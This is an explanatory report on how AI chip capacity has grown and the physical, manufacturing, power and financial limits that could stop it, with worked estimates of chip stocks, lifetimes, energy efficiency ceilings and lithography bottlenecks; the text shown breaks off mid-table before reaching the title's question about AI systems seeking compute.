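# Limits to the growth of computing hardware: what they would do to advanced AI, and whether an AI system would seek compute of its own

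## What hardware growth is, and four ways it can stop

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialized chips, which they install in data centers by the tens of thousands. The combined computing power of these chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and AI systems have become far more capable over the same years. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement would continue if hardware growth ended. They also disagree about what such an end means, which could be chips that no longer get faster, factories that cannot expand, or a war or ban that halts deliveries. These events would have such different consequences that it helps to put numbers on them first.

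### Chips, operations and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip performs very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs a series called Trainium. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" usually means the computing work that a developer uses or has available. People measure it in FLOP for a finished job, such as training one model, and in chips for capacity.

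Counting chips is misleading because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, therefore converts all chips into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. (8-bit numbers are imprecise but good enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

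H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications on paper, but real work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold while the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A Russian account of the same estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that when Epoch AI checked its model against a real system, the newest Nvidia chips delivered about half the calculated throughput. H100-equivalents remain the best common unit for the world's chips, but they probably understate recent growth for some uses.

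Developers use compute to train models for release, to test research ideas before large training runs, and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. At OpenAI, research and training together took roughly half of the compute in 2025 and inference took the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company short of chips can therefore choose which of these uses to cut.

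### Where the growth comes from

Each year's chips add more computing power than the last year's because each chip does more and factories ship more of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the gain in performance per chip at about 1.6 times a year since 2015. Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6 times in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.6 implies that the number of chips has also grown about 1.6 times a year. This estimate is rough because the performance figure describes new designs, and customers keep buying older ones for a while. The split is clearer for Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2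 million H100-equivalents. More chips account for most of that doubling, and better chips for the remaining factor of 1.2.

The same growth can also be divided by money: the computing power a buyer gets equals the dollars spent times the computing power per dollar. The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, relays, has performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023, and with that figure the product is 2.5, the same as in the sales data. The close match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment. Still, it suggests that spending has contributed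 somewhat more than better chips have. (Better chips appear in both calculations, so multiplying chip numbers, chip quality and spending together would count the same growth twice.)

The compute used in a single training run also depends on how long the run lasts. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs. Developers can lengthen a run without new hardware, but if it goes on too long, the model will be out of date by the time it is finished.

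Developers want all this compute because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. In a simple form the error is *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α, where *C* is training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and α are constants estimated from the runs. If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining removable error by about 11%. The formula predicts error, but further evidence is needed to tell which tasks a model with that error can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes such laws as highly predictive over a limited range and points to cases where simple ones break down. Algorithmic progress can also substitute for hardware, because it allows the same performance with less compute. Effective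 compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. The paper multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product of 11.25 down to a tenfold growth in effective compute each year. If growth in hardware and investment stopped, effective compute would still triple each year by these figures, provided that algorithmic progress does not itself need more hardware.

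### Four things that "hardware growth stops" can mean

The stock of chips, *S*, is the total installed, and the flow, *A*, is the amount the industry adds in a year. If owners retire an amount *R* in the same year, the stock grows by the fraction (*A* − *R*)/*S*.

In the mildest case, chips stop improving. New chips are no faster and no cheaper per operation than last year's, but factories can still ship more of them. At the rates above, the amount of compute added each year would be about 1.6 times the previous year's, instead of 2.5 times, for as long as buyers could pay for it. Their spending would have to grow just as fast, since each extra unit of compute would cost as much as the one before.

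In a production plateau, *A* stops growing. The industry delivers the same amount of computing power every year, so the stock still rises, but by a smaller percentage each time. Flat spending alone would not cause a plateau while chips keep improving, because the same budget would buy more compute each year. Epoch AI therefore expects that the stock could keep growing for years after spending levels off.

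In a stock plateau, *A* equals *R*, so new chips only replace retired ones and total compute stays constant. Any production plateau becomes a stock plateau if it lasts long enough.

The last case is a supply cut-off, in which *A* falls to zero or close to it. The stock then shrinks as old chips fail or their owners switch them off.

### A worked example

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that cumulative sales of AI chips had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock had tripled during that year. This implies that the stock grew by about 13.3 million in 2025, from about 6.7 million. If production had stopped growing at that point and the industry had kept adding 13.3 million every year, the stock would reach 33.3 million at the end of 2026, a rise of 67%. It would grow by 40% in 2027 and by 29% in 2028, to 60 million.

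For comparison, if the yearly addition kept growing 2.5-fold, the stock would reach about 345 million at the end of 2028, nearly six times as much. If spending stayed flat and chip performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, it would reach about 89 million. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, give about 200 million for the same date, but they count chips and double the count every nine months. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling refers to the computing power of newly sold chips, which grows partly because designs get faster, so the number of chips should take longer than nine months to double.

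If production plateaus, retirements eventually stop the stock from growing. When every chip lasts six years, the stock can't exceed six years of additions. At 13.3 million a year, it would reach about 80 million at the end of 2030 and stay there. In general, the stock settles at the yearly addition times the lifetime of a chip.

Actual production has already exceeded the level in this example. Epoch AI estimated cumulative sales at about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and 2.6-fold growth over the following year implies about 31 million in mid-2026. That figure is approximate because it combines two editions of the estimates, but it means the industry added about 19 million in twelve months. Freezing production at that rate would give similar growth rates (about 62%, 38% and 28%) but a much higher ceiling, near 115 million. Delaying the plateau by half a year therefore raises the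 final stock by more than 40%.

These totals are uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for particular chips extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. If that takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million were in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has so far found no statistically significant slowdown in additions since 2024, and says any apparent dip may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

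### How long chips last

The ceiling of 80 million depends on an assumed lifetime of six years. It would be 40 million with a lifetime of three years and about 107 million with a lifetime of eight.

Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, the South China Morning Post reports. Meta changed its assumption to 5.5 years for most of its servers in its 2025 accounts, according to Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. The investor Michael Burry thinks such figures are far too high. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reported. He considers two or three years realistic, according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*. The same article quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who expected chips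 to lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years.

The market has since moved against that view, because a four-year-old chip is still worth running when its owner cannot get enough new ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Elon Musk told SpaceX investors that old H100s rent for more than they did when new, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Both men run companies that own many of these chips, so their claims alone are weak evidence. But Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour of GPU time had risen by about 30% during 2026.

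Epoch AI estimates that chips are used in frontier training for a median of 3.9 years. It counts from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. After that, the chip can still serve users or run experiments, so it remains part of the stock.

Physical failure sets the outer limit on how long hardware can last, but evidence about failure rates is thin. Gulf News cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9% in the hardware behind its Llama model. If all those failures were permanent, about 43% of a fleet would be gone after six years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected anecdotes that point to longer lives. Google claims to have eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and an anonymous commenter described a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. In February 2026 the head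 of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100. This last claim is weaker than it sounds, because Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020, so the oldest were at most about six years old.

Owners retire working chips mostly to free power and floor space for better ones. If better ones stopped coming, owners would have much less reason to do this. Chips would therefore probably stay in use for more than six years, though failures and a lack of spare parts would eventually force owners to retire them.

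This matters most in a supply cut-off. The table shows the stock in millions of H100-equivalents, starting from the end of 2025. It is based on Epoch AI's estimate that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, and it counts all older hardware as dating from 2023.

| End of year | Production plateau, six-year life | Supply cut-off, six-year life | Supply cut-off, 9% lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
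| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 2027 | 46.7 | 20 | 16.6 |
| 2028 | 60 | 20 | 15.1 |
| 2029 | 71.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| 2030 | 80 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 2031 | 80 | 0 | 11.4 |

Two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old at the start, because it had just tripled. With a fixed six-year life, almost no compute is lost for three years, and then nearly all of it disappears between 2029 and 2031. With steady failures, the decline starts at once, but more than half of the stock is still running after six years. A real fleet would probably follow the last column more closely, since operators would keep using working chips after six years if they couldn't replace them. If chips last three years, the figure used here for Burry's view, the whole stock would be gone by the end of 2028.

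A production plateau would thus leave developers with several times the compute they had at the end of 2025, while a cut-off would leave them dividing a shrinking supply. It is unclear what could cause either, how much of AI's progress would be lost, and who would get the remaining chips. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so they would be bidding against other users. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the output of AI models already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

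## Physical limits on what a chip can do

Physics mostly limits how good a chip can get, because transistors can't shrink forever, every operation needs some energy, and data takes time to move. Some of these limits are much closer than others. Today's chips use millions of times the theoretical minimum energy per operation, but delays in moving data may start to hamper the largest training runs before 2030.

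### How chips improved until the mid-2000s

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip calculates by turning billions of them on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. Engineers call this trend Moore's law and usually state it as a doubling about every two years.

Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to *CV*², where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and *V* is the voltage. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of *s*, then *C* falls by a factor of *s* and the energy per switch by a factor of *s*³. The transistor can also switch *s* times as often, so its power falls by a factor of *s*². Since *s*²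 times as many transistors now fit in the same area, each square millimeter uses as much power as before. Under this rule, known as Dennard scaling, chips gained transistors and speed without getting hotter.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and designs that work at lower voltages leak more. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to a 2023 essay in Asterisk, and the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. (CMOS is the standard type of transistor circuit.)

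### What has carried the gains since

Nvidia's chips nevertheless became about 1,000 times faster at AI inference between 2012 and 2023. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, broke down this gain in the slides for his Hot Chips talk, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, and better manufacturing processes only 2.5. These multiply to 500, which leaves a factor of about 2 for sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero). Dally gave a similar account of a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years in a 2026 talk, according to a summary of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

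Most of these gains are available only once. A circuit that multiplies two *n*-bit numbers needs roughly *n*² logic gates, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller, which matches Dally's figure. The newest chips already support 4-bit numbers, which can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

A chip spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction, so it uses less energy on this overhead when one instruction starts a whole matrix multiplication instead of a single operation. But little of this overhead is left to remove. In slides hosted by Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy reports that control logic takes up 30% of the silicon in an ordinary processor core and 2% in an early Google TPU. The gains from sparsity are also limited, because a model gets worse if developers set too many of its numbers to zero.

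Chipmakers can also keep stacking memory chips beside the processor and putting more silicon into one package, but each step takes more silicon and usually more power. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, contains 12 Nvidia and memory chips, according to Nvidia. It can do 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, nearly nine times as many as an H100. But its power rating is reportedly 2.3 kilowatts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*), compared with 0.7 for the H100, so it does about 2.7 times as many operations per joule.

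For 16-bit numbers, the gain per joule over the same four years is only about 1.2-fold, or 1.6-fold at Rubin's earlier rating of 1.8 kilowatts. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, which now designs its chips mainly for numbers with fewer bits, but it suggests that much of the recent gain in efficiency has come from lower precision.

### The Landauer limit

Any computer that erases information has to give off some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum in 1961. Before erasure a bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Halving the number of possible states lowers the bit's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature *T* this takes heat of at least

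*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin (27°C), the Landauer limit (*kT* ln 2) is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which omits the ln 2, but the difference is negligible compared with their other uncertainties. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) cites a 2012 *Nature* paper that reported experimental confirmation of the limit.

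Current chips are far from this limit. According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs can do 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second, not counting sparsity. That works out to 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 25 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit.

But an operation erases more than one bit, so the true gap is smaller. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about 10 erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The same data center performs 7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, about 5 million times less. Energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, closing the gap would take about 46 years.

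### Why today's transistors stop much earlier

A transistor that switched with only *kT* ln 2 of energy would be useless because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs 10 to 350 times as much. One operation also takes many switches. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at any time, so an operation takes at least about 30 switches. Control circuits and other overhead could raise this to 3,000.

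Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, in proportion to their length, their capacitance per unit of length and the square of the voltage. The capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter since at least 2007, and thinner wires don't help much because their higher resistance slows the signal. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts would save more. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but in studies of real circuits, leakage made anything below about 0.2 volts wasteful.

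Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a range, drew values from the ranges many times, and added up the energy for switches and wires. Their central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, which gave an efficiency 207 times that of the H100. The standard deviation is a factor of about 5, so the possible improvement could easily be as low as 40 times or as high as 1,000 times. The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information and recover most of the energy they use. These could in principle beat even the Landauer limit, but they are very hard to build.

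Forethought still used a figure of about 200 in 2025, and Rubin leaves most of that headroom unused. By the ratings above, the ceiling is 150 to 310 times Rubin's efficiency. The gap is larger for 4-bit numbers because Rubin processes them only twice as fast as 8-bit ones, while the *n*² rule would allow four times as fast. Engineers could probably close some of this gap. NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons* describes a test chip that did nearly 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, about seven times Rubin's rating, although a test chip may lack much of what a product needs.

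If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s. If the estimate were off by a factor of 5, that date would move by about five years.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* put the maximum speed of one transistor-based GPU at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second. Rubin has reached that range, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴, but the limit has turned out to matter less because AI developers now do most of their arithmetic with numbers of fewer than 32 bits.

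### Memory bandwidth

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. Asterisk reports that over about 20 years, peak arithmetic speed grew 90,000-fold while the speed of reading from memory grew 30-fold. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory also takes as much energy as about 500 operations on such numbers, according to typical figures listed by Ho and colleagues.

Chips get around this by using each number they fetch many times. An H100 has to do 299 multiply-and-add steps for every byte it moves to or from memory, or its arithmetic units will sit idle (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*). Multiplying matrices allows this much reuse only if they are large. By the same calculation, Rubin needs about 456 steps per byte, because its stacked memory is nearly six times as fast as the H100's but its 8-bit arithmetic is nearly nine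 times as fast.

An essay in Asterisk considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth slowed training so much that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released it in 2025. The scenario didn't sufficiently account for the memory that comes with each additional chip, which lets a developer increase total bandwidth by buying more chips.

### The largest run that fits in three months

However, more chips do not always make a training run faster. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change, and update them. The next step can't start until the update is finished, and within a step the chips have to compute the model's layers in order. To finish a larger run in the same time, the developer has to divide each step among more chips. Each chip then has less arithmetic to do, but it still has to exchange data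 with the others.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled three-month training runs. They found that H100s start to spend much of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. The limit for the A100, the H100's slower predecessor, is 3 × 10²⁸. Faster arithmetic can therefore lower the limit if the links between chips don't speed up as much.

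A developer can speed up the run by adding chips, though each one contributes less, until delays set an absolute limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence per step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds and a three-month run can fit about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens (pieces of text) per batch, the run would process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model could have 440 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

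The compute used in the largest possible run is proportional to (*bt*/*Lτ*)², where *b* is the batch size, *t* the length of the run, *L* the number of blocks and *τ* the delay per multiplication. Running for six months instead of three would allow four times as much compute. The table shows how other changes would move the point at which H100s start to lose efficiency.

| Change | Run size at which efficiency drops (FLOP) |
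|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links as fast as those inside one server between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows faster with run size | 3 × 10³³ |

Better hardware helps most when it both shortens delays and speeds up links. Larger batches could help far more, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch barely improves the update. The last row relies on one company's finding about how quickly that size increases as runs grow, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the result rather optimistic. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, though it is unclear how much performance they would lose.

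In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the first limit in about three years and the absolute limit in about seven. Newer hardware should have raised the first limit, since Rubin systems connect 72 GPUs with fast links, compared with 8 in the H100 servers they modeled. Developers may also run out of money before they reach the absolute limit, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

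### What chipmakers plan

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, still plans smaller transistors, but the steps are getting small. Its A14 process is due in 2028, and A13, due in 2029, will save 6% of a chip's area, according to TSMC (2026). A12, also due in 2029, will supply power from the back of the chip. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that A16, an earlier process, has slipped from 2026 to 2027. Process names no longer describe real dimensions. On a "3-nanometer" chip, the distance from one transistor gate to the next is 48 nanometers, and the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that it will fall only to 38 nanometers by 2037.

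TSMC's plans for packages are much more ambitious. It measures package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. It now makes 5.5-reticle packages. It plans a 14-reticle package in 2028, with room for about 10 large processor dies and 20 memory stacks, and a 40-reticle system in 2029. The increase from 5.5 to 14 reticles in two years is about 1.6-fold a year, the same rate at which performance per chip has grown since 2015. If a whole package is counted as one chip, performance per chip could therefore keep rising for several years even if transistors hardly improved, but each package would need more silicon.

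The company also plans to start producing optical links in 2026 that sit inside the package and have a tenth of the delay of plug-in versions. Faster links would address part of the data-movement problem, but links cause only some of the delay in each step.

### How soon physics could stop the growth

Physics alone could produce only the mildest of the four cases, in which chips stop improving. Factories could still make the same chip in growing numbers, so a production plateau, a stock plateau or a cut-off would need another cause. The data-movement limits apply to single training runs, so developers could still use additional chips for experiments, inference or several smaller runs.

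Today's transistors would reach their efficiency ceiling around the early 2040s if the recent trend held, but the trend could slow long before then. Moving to 4-bit arithmetic will use up most of the gain from lower precision. If efficiency then improved only as fast as it has for 16-bit numbers since the H100, it would grow about 5 to 12% a year instead of 40%. The slowdown could come around 2030, although this is a rough guess from two chips.

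Electricity would probably become a problem sooner. If the stock of compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, AI's power use would grow about 2.4-fold a year, or a hundredfold in just over five years. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so a hundredfold increase would take 10 to 30% of what the world generates now.

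## Limits on how many chips can be made, powered and paid for

How long companies can keep adding chips depends on a handful of suppliers, on electricity and on investors. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2024, and memory has limited it since 2025. The machines that print circuits will probably be the next limit. Neither shortage has stopped growth, but around 2030 the industry may run out of machines, electricity and money within a few years of each other.

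### From the lithography machine to the data center

Chips start out as silicon wafers, discs 30 centimeters wide. A lithography machine prints one layer of the circuit by shining light through a stencil onto a light-sensitive coating, and an advanced wafer goes through this about 70 times. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it.

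Factories called fabs use these machines to make two kinds of wafer. Logic wafers hold the processors that do the arithmetic, and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. Memory makers produce wafers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and stack the finished dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts processors and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS.

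The table shows the capacity of each link. Epoch AI estimated the figures for wafers, memory and packaging, and most of the expansion times come from an essay it published in 2025. The figures for data centers and turbines come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry.

| Link | Suppliers | Capacity and growth | Time to expand |
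|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML only | About 65 in 2026, up from 44 to 48 in 2025 | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC makes about 90% | 3.2–3.5 million in 2025 | 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4–5 to build one |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in 2025, up from $18 billion | About 2 years for a new fab |
| CoWoS packaging | Almost entirely TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000–40,000 | Less than for a fab |
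| Data centers | Many | About 20 gigawatts added in the US in 2026 | 8 months to 2 years, longer for the largest |
| Power | Three makers of the most efficient gas turbines, about 16 of gas generators in all | About 60 gigawatts of large turbines a year | 2–3 years for a large plant |

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the AI chips sold outside China. In 2025 their chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. AI's true share is somewhat higher, because Epoch AI does not yet track smaller designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

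Since HBM and CoWoS go almost exclusively into AI chips, AI companies can get more of them only if suppliers expand. TSMC quickly expanded CoWoS packaging, which is much simpler than making chips. It nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and the shortage eased.

AI companies can also outbid the makers of phones and PCs for logic wafers. If AI's use of wafers grew 1.6-fold a year, like the number of AI chips, it would rise from 12% of the 2025 supply to all of it in four and a half years, so growth could continue that long without new fabs. The actual time is shorter, because new AI chips contain more silicon and need the most advanced wafers. Patel thinks the wafers that could be diverted to AI already have been, and his company expected Nvidia alone to use more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027. His view seems too pessimistic for advanced logic as a whole, although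 it may be right for the newest process.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), US chip designers' demand for HBM grew even faster than the number of chips, because each new chip carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

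Patel traces the memory shortage to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building fabs. Prices did not rise sharply until 2025, and the companies then took three to six months to start building. Since a fab takes two years to build, new ones will make little difference before late 2027 or 2028.

HBM also takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so AI companies could get far more memory if their chips worked with the ordinary kind. But ordinary DRAM is too slow. Memory connects along the edge of a chip, where space is limited. A stack of the newest HBM takes up about 13 millimeters of that edge and has 2,048 data lines, each carrying 10 billion bits a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second in total. Ordinary DRAM in the same space delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, a twentieth to a fortieth as much, so a processor that relied on it would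 spend most of its time waiting for data.

That leaves the memory that now goes into phones and PCs, which was more than half of the total in March 2026. Patel expected rising memory prices to cut phone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, with cheap phones accounting for most of the drop. These are one vendor's forecasts, but memory makers are investing as if high demand will last. They provided 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and ASML expects its sales to them to grow by about 75% over the year.

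### How many chips the lithography machines allow

Logic and memory makers compete for the same EUV machines, and Patel expects these to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He estimates that making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to draw a gigawatt of power takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers need about 1.1 million exposures. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million, so the others need about five exposures each on average.

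He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it therefore makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, so making a gigawatt of chips per year takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines at the start of 2026. Patel expects ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Those machines could produce roughly 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The industry was adding 20 to 30 gigawatts a year when he made the estimate.

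ASML's plans already exceed Patel's figures for new machines. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and would raise this by 30% in 2027. It was considering another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 that year. Patel did not expect that level before 2030, even with aggressive expansion. By October ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

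Patel thinks ASML can't expand faster because its suppliers can't. The mirrors, for example, come from Carl Zeiss, where he guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialized people make them. But ASML's finance chief told analysts that the limit was assembly speed, not the supply chain, according to Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. If so, ASML has more room to expand than Patel assumes, since speeding up its own assembly is easier than training mirror makers. Its plans for 2027 and 2028 don't require new clean rooms, according to StatementDog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Larger increases may have to wait for a new site in Eindhoven, which won't open before 2029.

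Plans to expand production can also fail. In 2022 ASML planned to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Weak orders may explain part of the gap, since ASML may have had capacity it didn't use.

If ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the total will reach 730 to 780. However, heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that chips from a new production line go on sale over a year after a machine is delivered. Many of the machines delivered in 2029 and 2030 would therefore not make any of the chips sold in 2030.

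Patel's assumption about speed matters much more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. These ratings depend on the dose, the amount of light each part of the wafer receives, because higher doses take longer. Van Gerven reports that the current model processed over 220 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter when it was new. The existing fleet also includes much slower machines, and any machine loses time when it has to wait for wafers.

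Epoch AI's wafer estimate provides a rough check on Patel's speed. If each of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers made in 2025 had needed 20 exposures, the total would have been 64 to 70 million. At Patel's speed, 250 to 300 machines can make about 150 to 180 million exposures a year, so logic would have used about 40% of their capacity. Memory, other chips and development work could plausibly account for the rest. If the machines had averaged 160 exposures an hour, the rated speed of the previous model, logic would have used only about a fifth of their capacity. Patel's speed therefore looks closer to what the machines achieve, although some may have been idle for lack of orders and could do more.

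| Assumption changed | Gigawatts of AI chips a year |
|---|---|
| None (700 machines, 75 wafers an hour, 90% uptime) | 207 |
| ASML's current plans, with 110 machines a year after 2028 | 216–231 |
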